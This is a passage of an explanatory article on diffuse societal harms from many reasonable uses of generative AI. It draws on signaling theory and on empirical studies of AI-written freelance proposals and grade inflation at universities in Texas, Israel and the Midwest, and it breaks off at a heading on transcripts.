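# Diffuse harms from many individually reasonable AI uses

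## How reasonable choices can add up to harm

A diffuse harm arises from many acts, none of which causes noticeable damage alone. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver has a good reason to be on the road, and no single driver causes the jam. Economists and lawyers studied such harms in transport, fishing and pollution long before AI. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, brings the same pattern into areas where it used to be rare, because it makes certain tasks nearly effortless. A job applicant uses it to polish a cover letter, a student to finish an essay, a scientist to draft a referee's report, and a programmer to answer a question they would otherwise have posted on a public forum. Each of them benefits, but together such uses may weaken hiring, grading and peer review, and reduce the variety of writing and the stock of public knowledge. How large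 these losses are, and in some cases whether they outweigh the gains, remains unsettled.

### Neither misuse nor malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, sorts the risks into three categories. In misuse, someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The categories can overlap, but the polished cover letter involves neither misuse nor malfunction. The applicant wants a job and doesn't mean to harm anyone, and the chatbot did what the applicant asked.

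Diffuse harms are one kind of systemic risk, in which removing any one user would make no detectable difference. If one firm's software makes the same mistake in a thousand hospitals, the harm is widespread but not diffuse, because it has a single source that an engineer can repair. A person who uses AI to send ten thousand applications in a week is also a poor fit, because an employer would notice that act by itself.

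Better models do not remove this kind of harm. Much AI safety work aims at alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that systems which each behave as intended can still produce a bad result together. In one of his examples, people could always submit hundreds of comments, applications or filings, but the labor involved kept the numbers down, and institutions came to rely on that. AI removes the labor. The example draws on *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Li, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which traces a class of political risks to widespread deployment rather than individual outputs. Both are position papers that propose a mechanism but do not measure how often it operates.

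Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, instead classifies harms by who suffers them. She separates individual harm, collective harm (the sum of similar harms to members of a group) and societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares, over and above that sum. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. It wrongs the person it misidentifies and, added up, the group to which that person belongs, but it also damages the interest of people it never scans in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. This harm is societal because of who suffers it, but it isn't diffuse, because diffuse harms come from many actors and this system has one deployer.

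### The railway at Ithaca

The classic example of this pattern is a passenger railway line that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. According to *A Closed Road* (2016), on the historical curiosities website Futility Closet, the train was the only reliable way into town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air whenever they could. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway shut it down in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters. The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn gave the episode its name in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). He pointed out that travelers chose one trip at a time, while the railway had to make one large decision about the whole line. A hundred customers who each pick the small option may never have chosen the large outcome that follows. Kahn argued that customers fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts" in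 which the market lets them choose.

Two terms from economics describe what went wrong. An externality is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the one who chooses it. Each car trip on a fine day took a fare away from the train line and slightly raised the risk of closure for everyone who would need the train in a snowstorm. A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does best by making one choice, but all do worse when everyone makes it.

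An example with invented figures shows how reasonable choices can add up to harm. Suppose each of a thousand travelers values driving on fine days at 20 a year and having a train in winter at 50 a year. If everyone rides the train all year, the line survives and each traveler gets 50, but if everyone drives on fine days, the line closes and each gets 20. A traveler who drives on fine days while everyone else rides all year gets 70, and one who rides all year while everyone else drives gets nothing. Whatever the others do, each traveler is 20 better off driving on fine days, unless that one traveler's fares decide whether the line survives.

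Whether Ithaca was worse off without its trains is harder to tell than the story suggests. Kahn proposed asking each resident how much they would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service, and comparing the answer with what they actually spent. From introspection, he thought the pledge would have been larger, but that is only one economist's judgment. Even a larger pledge counts against the closure only if all the pledges together would have covered the cost of running the trains. Otherwise, closing the line was the right decision and the commuters' dismay was ordinary regret.

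The same doubt applies to most diffuse harms. People can regret an outcome without having been willing to pay to prevent it, and the small choices that led to it were worth something to those who made them. Ithaca was an easy case in one respect, because the railway made a final decision on a known date and the commuters knew what they had lost. By contrast, nearly half the marshes on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts, with no single decision or date that marked the overall loss.

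### A letter that only good applicants write

Many of the institutions that AI affects handle information about people. The standard theory here is costly signaling, in which an act reveals a hidden quality because it costs less for people who have that quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) developed the theory for hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and has to go by things the applicant can show, such as education. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the offered wage in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. Education sorts applicants only if it costs the more productive ones less, counting time and strain as well as money.

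In Spence's own example, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, because the extra pay covers their cost but not the cost to the others. Education then sorts the two groups perfectly, even though it teaches nothing in this model. It also leaves everyone worse off than if it did not exist as a signal. Without the signal, each worker would receive the average, 1.5. With it, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 minus a cost of more than 0.5.

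The same logic applies to cover letters, an example closer to AI, again with invented figures. Able workers are worth 100 to an employer and others 60, the two groups are equal in size, and competition between employers pushes pay up to what a worker is expected to be worth. Writing a good letter takes an able applicant time and effort worth 10, and takes anyone else 50. Suppose employers believe that only able applicants write good letters, so they pay 100 to applicants with one and 60 to those without. That belief will prove correct, because able applicants will write a letter and net 90, while the others would net only 50 by writing one, so they will go without and take 60.

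Now suppose a chatbot cuts the cost of a good letter to 1 for both groups. The first less able applicant to notice nets 99 instead of 60. Others follow, and employers discover after hiring that a good letter predicts ability less well than it used to. When half of the less able applicants write letters, the average letter-writer is worth about 87. When all of them do, the average is 80, and both groups net 79. No applicant gains by stopping, because employers would assume that anyone without a letter is less able and pay them 60. Spence described this outcome too, in which a requirement can persist although it conveys no information and serves no function. He also identified the externality that produces it: employers treat each applicant as the average of those who look the same, so one person's decision to send a signal changes what the signal is worth to others.

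The chatbot leaves the applicants better off in total. For one able applicant and one other, combined net pay rises from 150 to 158. They produce 160 in either case, but the effort they put into letters falls from 10 to 2. The able applicant is worse off by 11 and the other is better off by 19. A small social dilemma remains, because each would net 80 instead of 79 if nobody wrote letters and employers expected none.

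The result changes once it matters who does which job. Suppose the employer has demanding posts, where an able worker produces 100 and anyone else 20, and routine posts, where everyone produces 60. While the employer can still sort applicants by their letters, pay is exactly as before, 90 and 60 net. Once the letters no longer show who is able, the employer has to place people without knowing. Someone picked at random produces 60 on average in a demanding post, the same as in a routine one, so everyone earns 60. A letter no longer raises anyone's pay, and the pair's total net pay falls from 150 to 120.

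| Case | Able applicant nets | Other applicant nets | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of post, letter costs 10 and 50 | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| One kind of post, letter costs 1 for both | 79 | 79 | 158 |
| One kind of post, nobody writes letters | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Two kinds of post, letter costs 10 and 50 | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Two kinds of post, letter costs 1 for both | 60 | 60 | 120 |

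So in this model, losing the signal harms society only where matching the right person to the right job has value. Spence agreed with the objection that signaling in his example does have a social return, since it helps put the right people in the right jobs. He added that how good or bad the system is depends on the realistic alternatives for sorting people. The able lose 11 in one version and 30 in the other, but even that depends on the mix of applicants. In the version with one kind of job, if more than 77.5 percent of applicants were able, average pay would be so high that the able would also gain from the signal's collapse.

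The model leaves out what people learn by producing the signal, which matters more for essays than for cover letters. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) examines cases in which people develop skills by writing. A doctor thinks through a patient's case while writing the notes, but an AI scribe can produce the record without the doctor doing that thinking. Institutions can no longer rely on a finished text as proof that its author did the work. They can examine drafts or ask authors to explain their reasoning, but such checks cost money and still leave doubt, so institutions may judge only the output. Where they do, society loses both the skill and the information about who has it.

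Credentials such as grades and degrees are also signals, which others use to judge skill without testing it. Their value depends on the tests behind them. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) states the general rule that once people can easily fake what a certificate vouches for, the certificate no longer distinguishes real from fake and loses its value. People who earned their degrees honestly then lose too, as able letter-writers do.

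### What the acts use up, and who bears the cost

Cases of this kind differ in what the acts use up. With letters and credentials it is signal value, meaning how much an observer learns about a hidden quality. With the comments and filings in Großmann's example it is shared capacity, a limited amount of human attention on which many people draw. When a programmer stops posting on a forum, the loss is to a shared stock, which many people built and anyone can use. The difference matters because some of these losses are easier to repair than others. An employer can replace a useless letter with a test next month, but nobody can go back and write the public answers that programmers did not post last year.

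The second question is who is harmed, and it is seldom the people whose choices cause the harm or the company whose product makes those choices easy. In the letter example, the chatbot's developer loses nothing. Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that organizations that build AI systems do not bear the consequences of diffuse societal harms, and so have limited incentive to guard against them. He is mainly concerned with rare catastrophes, but the incentive is the same for slow losses. The people harmed also have little incentive to complain, because each person's share of the harm looks too small to justify the expense of challenging it. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. An applicant who has lost 11 out of 90 would not hire a lawyer, even if there were someone to sue.

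Company filings give a rough idea of how little diffuse harms affect the firms involved. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 recorded AI incidents to the companies' risk disclosures to US securities regulators, which must cover whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to social systems such as the information ecosystem or the democratic process. They argue that this is because such harms fall on everyone, so no single victim can hold the company to account.

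That category is broader than diffuse harm. For example, it includes a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. That harm came from one decision by one company. Incident databases probably cover harms that consist entirely of ordinary use even less well, because they collect events, and a slow decline in what a cover letter reveals involves no event that anyone could report.

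## Cover letters and hiring

If a chatbot lets everyone write a good letter with little effort, Spence's theory predicts that employers will learn less from letters. Economists have tested this with records of applications and employers' responses from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short remote jobs. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers came to rely much less on letters, but found no change in how many people employers hired or what they paid. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, calculated that without informative letters employers would hire noticeably fewer of the most able workers. Both results can be true, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people.

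### The AI Bid Writer

On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a job, and workers respond with a price and a short written proposal, which serves as a cover letter. The site ranks the applications mainly by a reputation score based on past jobs and reviews. The employer then opens private chats with a few applicants, which counts as a callback, and may hire one. On April 19, 2023, the site introduced the AI Bid Writer, a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Only workers on the $8.95-a-month Plus plan or a more expensive plan could use it. Employers could not see a worker's plan or whether the tool had written a proposal.

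Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring, or how closely a proposal fits the job, by comparing its words with those of the job post and giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and it reflects relevance rather than polish. For a job that involved adding a scrolling section to a website, a fluent but generic letter scored 0.001, while a misspelled note that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339 because it mentioned the scrolling and the demo site. Before the tool arrived, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 17 percent more likely to win the job.

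Nearly two-thirds of workers with access to the AI writing tool tried it, and it wrote 16.8 percent of all proposals after its launch. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of these within a minute of pressing the button to generate them.

The economists estimated the effect of access using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They compared 3,853 workers who had access with 14,395 who did not. Access raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations across all proposals from workers with access, most of whom used the tool only some of the time. For proposals the tool wrote, the estimated gain was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier proposals had been generic gained the most.

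The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. This is open to doubt because workers with access sent about nine times as many bids per active week as those without. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, which may have affected the two groups differently. Cui and colleagues assume that its effect had settled by the time the Bid Writer launched. Their tailoring result remains even if the groups' trends differed somewhat more after the launch than they ever had before it. The effect on callbacks is much less certain. Access seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback by 5.2 percent, from a base of about 7 in 100, but modest differences in trend between the groups could explain the whole increase.

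### Letters lose value for everyone

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change came within a month. Employers who had hired on the site before gave tailoring about half as much weight, while employers who had never hired there reduced its weight by 28.5 percent. Employers also relied more on reputation, whose link with callbacks grew 22 percent stronger.

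The tool also hurt workers who did not use it. Tailoring lost 70 percent of its value in proposals that the Bid Writer produced and 36 percent in the others. This is the externality from the cover-letter model. A worker who still read the job post and wrote a careful reply got less credit because the employer could not be sure whether the worker or the tool had written it.

These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected group of employers, because all of them received the new proposals at once. Workers probably used ChatGPT for some of the proposals they wrote without the Bid Writer, so the 52 percent may reflect the general spread of AI writing more than the effect of that tool. Tailoring also accounted for little of the variation in callbacks to begin with, 0.028 percent before the launch and 0.010 percent afterwards. Such small shares are common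 when an average of 51 people compete for each job, but they suggest that the letter was one of many things employers considered.

Galdin and Silbert found a similar decline over a longer period, using 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. If a worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application, they set the marks for customization to zero. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation stronger improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs where the average bid was $149. From late March 2024, the equivalent price cut was about $15. Over the same period, the equivalent price cut for a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from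 about $28 to $46.

Employers had good reason to value these proposals. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more customized proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on average, but that was enough to separate those who had read the job post from those who had not. Among proposals from the site's own AI tool, workers who spent more time scored lower on customization. Stronger proposals also stopped predicting success on the job.

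### A simulated market without letters

The site does not record workers' ability, so a count of hires cannot show whether employers chose worse people. Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations describing how workers and employers make choices, and estimated its unknown quantities from applications sent before ChatGPT's release.

In the model, each applicant has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest pay they would accept. The applicant chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. As in Spence's theory, effort is easier for abler workers. More effort produces a stronger proposal, apart from some luck. The employer sees the price, the proposal and a public record of the worker's reputation, country and time of arrival. The employer estimates the worker's ability from the proposal and the record, then hires the applicant with the best combination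 of estimated ability, record and price, or hires nobody.

Ability and cost are hidden, so the economists inferred them from what people did. They estimated how a worker's chance of winning changes with price and effort, and assumed that each worker had made the best available choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker bids $100 and has a 2 percent chance of winning, and each dollar off the price would add 0.04 percentage points to that chance. Cutting the price by a dollar loses the worker a dollar 2 percent of the time and wins an extra job 0.04 percent of the time. The loss and the gain balance if the job brings a profit of $50, so the worker's cost must be $50. Now suppose another minute spent on the proposal would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of winning. That minute would earn the worker 10 cents on average, and the worker stopped there, so the effort must have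 been as unwelcome as losing about 10 cents. Someone who stops much earlier, although another minute would bring the same return, must find effort harder, and the model treats that person as less able.

After estimating workers' ability, Galdin and Silbert calculated what employers could justifiably infer from a proposal and how much they would pay for ability. An additional standard deviation of ability was worth about $52 to an employer. Proposals were a fairly good guide to ability (correlation 0.55), whereas the public record explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability between workers. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, though the correlation was weak (0.19).

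In the final step, the economists removed proposals from this market. Workers competed on price, and employers judged each one by the average ability of people with the same public record. Employers then hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The average winning bid fell by 5 percent, from about $108 to $103. Able workers with high costs did worst. Employers hired them 24 percent less often because they could no longer show why they were worth the higher price.

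In this simulation, losing the letter mostly moved work and income from abler workers to less able ones, and the overall loss was much smaller than these shifts. Workers as a group lost 4 percent of their surplus, which is what they gain from the market minus their costs. Employers' surplus rose by less than 1 percent, because lower pay made up for lower ability. Total surplus fell by 1 percent.

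How far this applies to real hiring depends on what "ability" means. Galdin and Silbert infer it from how much effort people put into applications, so an excellent programmer who hates writing proposals counts as less able. The link between effort and five-star ratings gives the measure some support, but they could see ratings only for workers who had been hired. The simulation also assumes that letters lose all their value, so it describes a possible future market. In 2024, employers still valued stronger proposals more than half as much as they had before.

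### Why hiring totals did not change

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, or in what workers bid and earned. This conflicts little with the simulation's result for the number of hires, which fell by only 1.5 percent. Employers who can no longer tell applicants apart still need the work done, so they hire someone.

| | Before and after the Bid Writer, Cui and colleagues | Simulated market, Galdin and Silbert |
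|---|---|---|
| Value of letters to employers | About half lost, for callbacks | All lost |
| Jobs filled | No detectable change | 1.5 percent fewer |
| Pay | No detectable change | 5 percent lower |
| Ability of those hired | Not measured | Top fifth hired 19 percent less often, bottom fifth 14 percent more often |

The difference in pay is harder to explain. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the launch, while letters still had some value, so any fall in pay would probably have been smaller than 5 percent and difficult to see in weekly averages. They had no measure of ability, so a shift toward less able workers would show up in their data only if more jobs failed. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a serious decline, although a worker can complete a job badly.

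The simulation, by contrast, isolates the loss of letters from everything else that AI may have changed, but it leaves out some ways employers adapt. In the model, employers without letters have only the price and the public record to go on, whereas on the actual site they can also message applicants to ask how they would do the job.

Galdin and Silbert's raw data are inconclusive. The average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, about as much as in the simulation. But the number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, which could lower prices even if letters had not changed. The share of filled jobs won by the lowest bidder fell from 24 to 16 percent. One would expect that share to rise if employers had begun to choose mainly on price, though any one bidder is less likely to win when there are more of them.

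### When the right answer is known

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) avoided the problem of measuring ability by recruiting applicants whose background was already known. The applicants had worked in either data science or management consulting. Each wrote a pitch for a job in their own field and, posing as an expert, a pitch for a job in the other. They wrote first without ChatGPT and then revised the pitch with it. People with hiring experience in the field, who knew which writers had been able to use ChatGPT, read the pitches and estimated the probability that each writer had really worked in the role. A parallel experiment used entrepreneurs and investors. In all, 801 evaluators judged pitches by 343 writers.

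Pitches written with ChatGPT received higher ratings and varied less in quality. On average, evaluators put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45 percent with or without ChatGPT, close to the true share of about half. But they were worse at identifying the experts when writers used ChatGPT, and Cowgill and colleagues estimate that errors rose by 4 to 9 percent. The result depends on the measure. The average squared error rose by only about 1 percent, which could be due to chance, while the increase was clearer in the evaluators' uncertainty and in the logarithm of the error. Every ChatGPT pitch was also a second draft, so revision may account for part of the difference.

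The experiment supports the mechanism but suggests that the loss of information was modest, at least with the ChatGPT of mid-2023. In the economists' model, the effect depends on whether AI improves experts' pitches more than non-experts'. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, which made the pitches more informative. The economists suggest that these writers knew the English terms of their own field and could therefore direct the tool better there. Evaluators became more accurate in judging them, though this result was statistically clear on only one of the two measures of error.

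### Who gains and who loses

A weaker signal helps some applicants. In the simulation, less able workers, who also need the income, win jobs they would otherwise have lost. A signal that rewards fluent English can also exclude people who would do the job well. According to Cui and colleagues, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) found that software that mainly corrects spelling and grammar got more job seekers hired without making employers less satisfied. If good writing had been a costly signal of ability, we would expect employers to be disappointed with the people the software helped.

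These findings fit together if correcting a letter has a different effect from composing one. When Galdin and Silbert analyzed their nine questions separately, they found that before ChatGPT employers paid for customization, but not measurably for clear English, a professional tone or a mention of relevant skills. Software that corrects grammar leaves the customization to the worker. The Bid Writer also supplies the customization, from which employers could tell whether the worker had read the post.

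Able newcomers have more reason to worry. Employers were already reluctant to hire workers without reviews. According to the estimates from before ChatGPT, they treated a newcomer as if they had asked for about $87 more than an otherwise similar worker with a high reputation. A strong proposal could help close part of that gap. Proposals have since become less valuable and reputation more so, but workers can earn a reputation only by being hired.

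Neither study shows that employers have hired fewer newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, hiring rates changed much less between groups with different public records than between workers of different ability. But able newcomers may still lose jobs to less able people who also have no reviews, leaving the number of newcomers hired about the same.

Cui and colleagues warn that other labor markets may suffer more than Freelancer.com, where past reviews are easy to find. A graduate applying for a first job has no such record. University grades, the main credential that could replace it, face a similar problem.

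### More applications, and other ways to choose

In 2026, employers also have more letters to read. Dan Shapero, the chief executive of LinkedIn, says that people are sending 30 percent more applications than before the pandemic, and he describes "a sea of applicants" who look much alike (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Burleigh also cites data from the employment platform Simplify, whose users sent an average of 45 applications in May 2025, compared with 22 a month in 2024. Walker (2026), *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. That estimate comes from the recruiting firm Ashby, and the report behind it appears to date from 2023. If so, much of the increase may have come before AI writing tools were common.

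None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. People also apply more often when jobs are scarce, and the number of Americans hired each month is close to a ten-year low outside the pandemic. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues saw no large rise in applications after the Bid Writer launched. They think this may be because the site limits how many bids each worker can send per month. Such limits are rare elsewhere, and a recruiter with hundreds of similar letters has less time for each.

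Many employers are looking for evidence that is harder to fake. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators offered about 6 to 9 percent more for a background check when writers could use ChatGPT, an increase of a little over $2 per pitch. In a later survey, people in the hiring setting most often chose interviews when asked what they would prefer to a written pitch. AI systems now conduct many interviews. Walker cites a report by the hiring-software company Greenhouse in which 63 percent of US applicants said an AI system had interviewed them, and 38 percent said they had walked away from a job because of an AI interview.

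AI interviews might help applicants who are disadvantaged when employers rely more on reputation. *Better Together* (2025), on AI-assisted recruitment, suggests that reports from these interviews may be especially informative for early-career technical jobs, where résumés reveal little. However, an interview with a person takes up the employer's time as well as the applicant's, which gives the employer a reason to limit the number. An AI interview takes very little additional time for the employer, while the applicant still has to sit through it.

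Supervised work trials are harder to fake than cover letters, but employers can offer only so many of them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can prove their ability through both a written application and a trial. If trials are long enough, they are enough to identify the able applicants, and nobody needs to buy AI help to stand out. If trials are too short, employers still rely partly on the letter. Weaker applicants can easily imitate a good letter with AI, so an able one may have to produce a much more impressive letter to be recognized. Society can then end up worse off, even though employers still learn exactly who is able, because the extra effort and computing outweigh what AI saves.

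In Vaccari's model, the chatbot's developer can profit from making imitation easier, since able applicants then buy more AI help to stay ahead. Longer trials do not always solve the problem, because a developer without competitors may respond by changing its prices and selling to weaker applicants instead of able ones, so that employers learn less than before.

This is theory, with no estimate of how often it happens, but it identifies another externality on the employer's side. An employer considers its own costs and the accuracy of its choices, but not the effort that trials would save applicants on letters, so it may invest too little in trials. It may also invest too much, when a trial's added accuracy is worth less than the burden on applicants.

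## University grades

An employer who no longer trusts cover letters may turn to the transcript instead. The employer never sees the essays and exams behind the grades and relies on the instructor's judgment of them. But the instructor often sees only the finished work. If a chatbot improves it before the student hands it in, the grade goes up even though the instructor marks as before.

Students who don't use a chatbot can also lose when others do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of the 100 students in a course can write an A essay unaided and the other 70 would get a B. As in the cover-letter example, employers value the stronger students at 100 and the others at 60. While only the stronger students get A's, employers value an A student at 100. If half of the others then use a chatbot and get A's too, there are 65 A's, and the average A student is worth about 78. A strong student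 who didn't use a chatbot loses as much as one who did. Unlike a job applicant, who can always write a more impressive letter, the student has no good way to respond, because a transcript has no grade above an A.

The extra A's are a harm only if they do not reflect extra learning. Students may also use AI to understand the material better, in which case the higher grades are accurate. Economists have used records from universities in Texas, Israel and the American Midwest to try to separate grade increases that reflect learning from those that don't.

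### Grades at a Texas university

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied a large, selective public university in Texas that had no university-wide rule on students' use of AI. State law requires the university to post undergraduate syllabi online. His data cover 507,076 enrollments in 319 courses that each had more than 20 students every fall from 2018 to 2025.

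To measure how much of a course's work a chatbot could do, Chirikov had a language model read each course's fall 2022 syllabus and list the tasks it required, such as writing an essay or presenting findings. A course's exposure is the share of those tasks that involve writing or coding. Average exposure was 0.24, nearly all of it from writing. The university published these syllabi in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so instructors could not have chosen the tasks with ChatGPT in mind.

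The analysis is a difference-in-differences with a sliding scale of exposure in place of two groups:

*Y*<sub>ct</sub> = α<sub>c</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + β (Post<sub>t</sub> × Exposure<sub>c</sub>) + ε<sub>ct</sub>

*Y*<sub>ct</sub> is the share of A's in course *c* in year *t*. The constant α<sub>c</sub> allows for some courses always giving more A's than others, and λ<sub>t</sub> allows for changes that affect every course in a given year. Post<sub>t</sub> is 1 from 2023 onward and 0 before, and ε<sub>ct</sub> is the variation the other terms don't explain. β measures how much more the share of A's rose after ChatGPT in a course with an exposure of 1 than in one with an exposure of 0.

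Chirikov estimated β at 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. The same change in exposure raised the grade point average, which counts an A as 4 and a B as 3, by 0.12. Most of the new A's replaced A-minuses and B-pluses, and the share of D's and F's did not change. Before ChatGPT, grades in courses with high and low exposure had followed similar trends, as the method requires.

Better grades could still mean that students had learned more, or that stronger students had moved into writing courses. Either would raise marks in supervised exams as well as at home, but a chatbot can replace a student's effort only in unsupervised work. Chirikov therefore split the courses by how much take-home work counted toward the final grade. In courses where it counted for 30 percent (the median) or less, the estimated effect of full exposure was about 2 points, which could easily be chance. In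 courses where it counted for more, the estimated effect was 16 points larger.

This is the best evidence in the paper that chatbots were doing students' work. Students may also have learned more, because the estimate for the other courses is too imprecise to rule out a real gain of about 10 points. Chirikov also had no record of which students used AI.

He added a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where no effect should appear. He replaced writing and coding with oral presentations, which AI was much less able to do for students. The estimated rise in A's was 6 points, with a standard error of 9. That is consistent with no effect and with an effect as large as the one for writing and coding, so the test adds little evidence.

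### Three points rather than thirteen

Some press reports made the rise sound much larger than it was. Gizmodo, for example, reported a 30 percent increase in A's in "AI-exposed courses." That figure is the 13 points divided by the 44 percent of grades that were A's in fall 2022. But the 13 points are the estimated difference between a course with no writing or coding tasks and one made up only of them, and three-quarters of the courses had an exposure of 0.36 or less. At the average exposure of 0.24, the estimate implies a rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13), or about 4 in a homework-heavy course.

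The share of A's across all the courses rose from 44 percent in fall 2022 to 48 percent in fall 2025. The estimate does not imply that AI caused three of those four points, because it compares the average of the three years after ChatGPT with the average of the five years before, rather than 2025 with 2022. It also measures only the difference between courses. If AI raised grades by the same amount everywhere, λ<sub>t</sub> would absorb the rise and the estimate would not include it.

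Harvard's grades rose far more over a longer period. A's rose from 24 percent of undergraduate letter grades in 2005 to 60 percent in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* (2026). Most of that rise came before ChatGPT. The share had reached about 35 percent by 2011, and the dean of Harvard College ordered a review of grading in May 2022. Even if every Harvard course had consisted entirely of writing and coding, and grades had responded to AI as they did in the Texas courses, AI would account for 13 of the 36 percentage points.

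Grade inflation has causes older than AI. Chirikov cites research showing that instructors who grade generously get better student evaluations, and that universities competing to place their graduates have reason to copy each other's leniency. AI adds to a problem that instructors and universities had already created through individually reasonable choices.

### Two other universities

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) followed about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university from 2018 to 2024. It compared courses in which at least 40 percent of the grade came from take-home work or presentations with courses in which at most 10 percent did. After ChatGPT's release, grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points more, on a 100-point scale, in the courses with more take-home work or presentations. The study compared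 the same student's grades in both kinds of course, so differences in ability between students cannot explain the result.

The weakest students gained the most, and the chance of failing fell by 30 percent. In Texas, the change came at the top of the scale. In both cases, grades ended up closer together, which makes it harder to distinguish students by their grades. Hausman and colleagues also found that students' rankings became less consistent after ChatGPT, which they interpret as a weaker link between skill and grades.

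They then looked at second-year students. Those who had access to AI in their introductory courses scored about 0.9 points higher in later courses where AI could help and about 0.5 points lower in those where it could not, though the drop could be chance. If the drop is real, the first-year grades overstated what these students could do alone.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less than the first two studies. It analyzed 1.2 million enrollments in 1,391 courses at a public university in the Midwest, and used syllabi from 2019 to measure how much of each course's final grade came from unsupervised work.

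The main difficulty was separating AI's effect from the pandemic's. In 2020, courses moved online and instructors relied much more on take-home work, and they had only partly returned to supervised exams when ChatGPT appeared. If the pandemic's effects had ended by 2023, AI raised grades in a fully unsupervised course by 0.01 grade points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If they lasted in full, AI raised grades by 0.07 points. The true figure probably lies between the two. Even 0.07 points is only about two years of that university's ordinary grade inflation before the pandemic.

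The results disagree less than they seem to. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put all three on a 4-point scale, on which the step from B to B-plus is 0.3, and compared courses with high and low exposure:

| Study | Courses compared | Extra rise in grades after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues, Israel | At least 40 percent of the grade open to AI, against at most 10 percent | 0.04 to 0.10, depending on how one converts the 100-point scale |
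| Chirikov, Texas | Some writing or coding tasks, against none | 0.03 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, Midwest | Top third by share of unsupervised work, against bottom third | −0.02 to 0.05, depending on the pandemic's effects |

They also point out that the Israeli result is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only courses whose format stayed the same. Some of the apparent effect of AI there may come from changes in grading.

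Grades can become less informative even if the average stays the same, because different students may now be getting the A's. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested this using scores from the SAT and ACT admissions tests. Before the pandemic, a student with 100 more SAT points than a classmate earned on average 0.21 more grade points in the same course. After ChatGPT's release, this link weakened across the university, but no more so in courses with more unsupervised work. They could rule out an additional weakening of more than about a sixth in those courses.

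This is somewhat reassuring about ranking, but test scores measure what students knew before they arrived. If two students with the same score take the same course, and one learns the material while the other has a chatbot do the assignments, this analysis would not detect the difference. The records also end in fall 2025, and chatbots have improved since then.

### What employers can still read from a transcript

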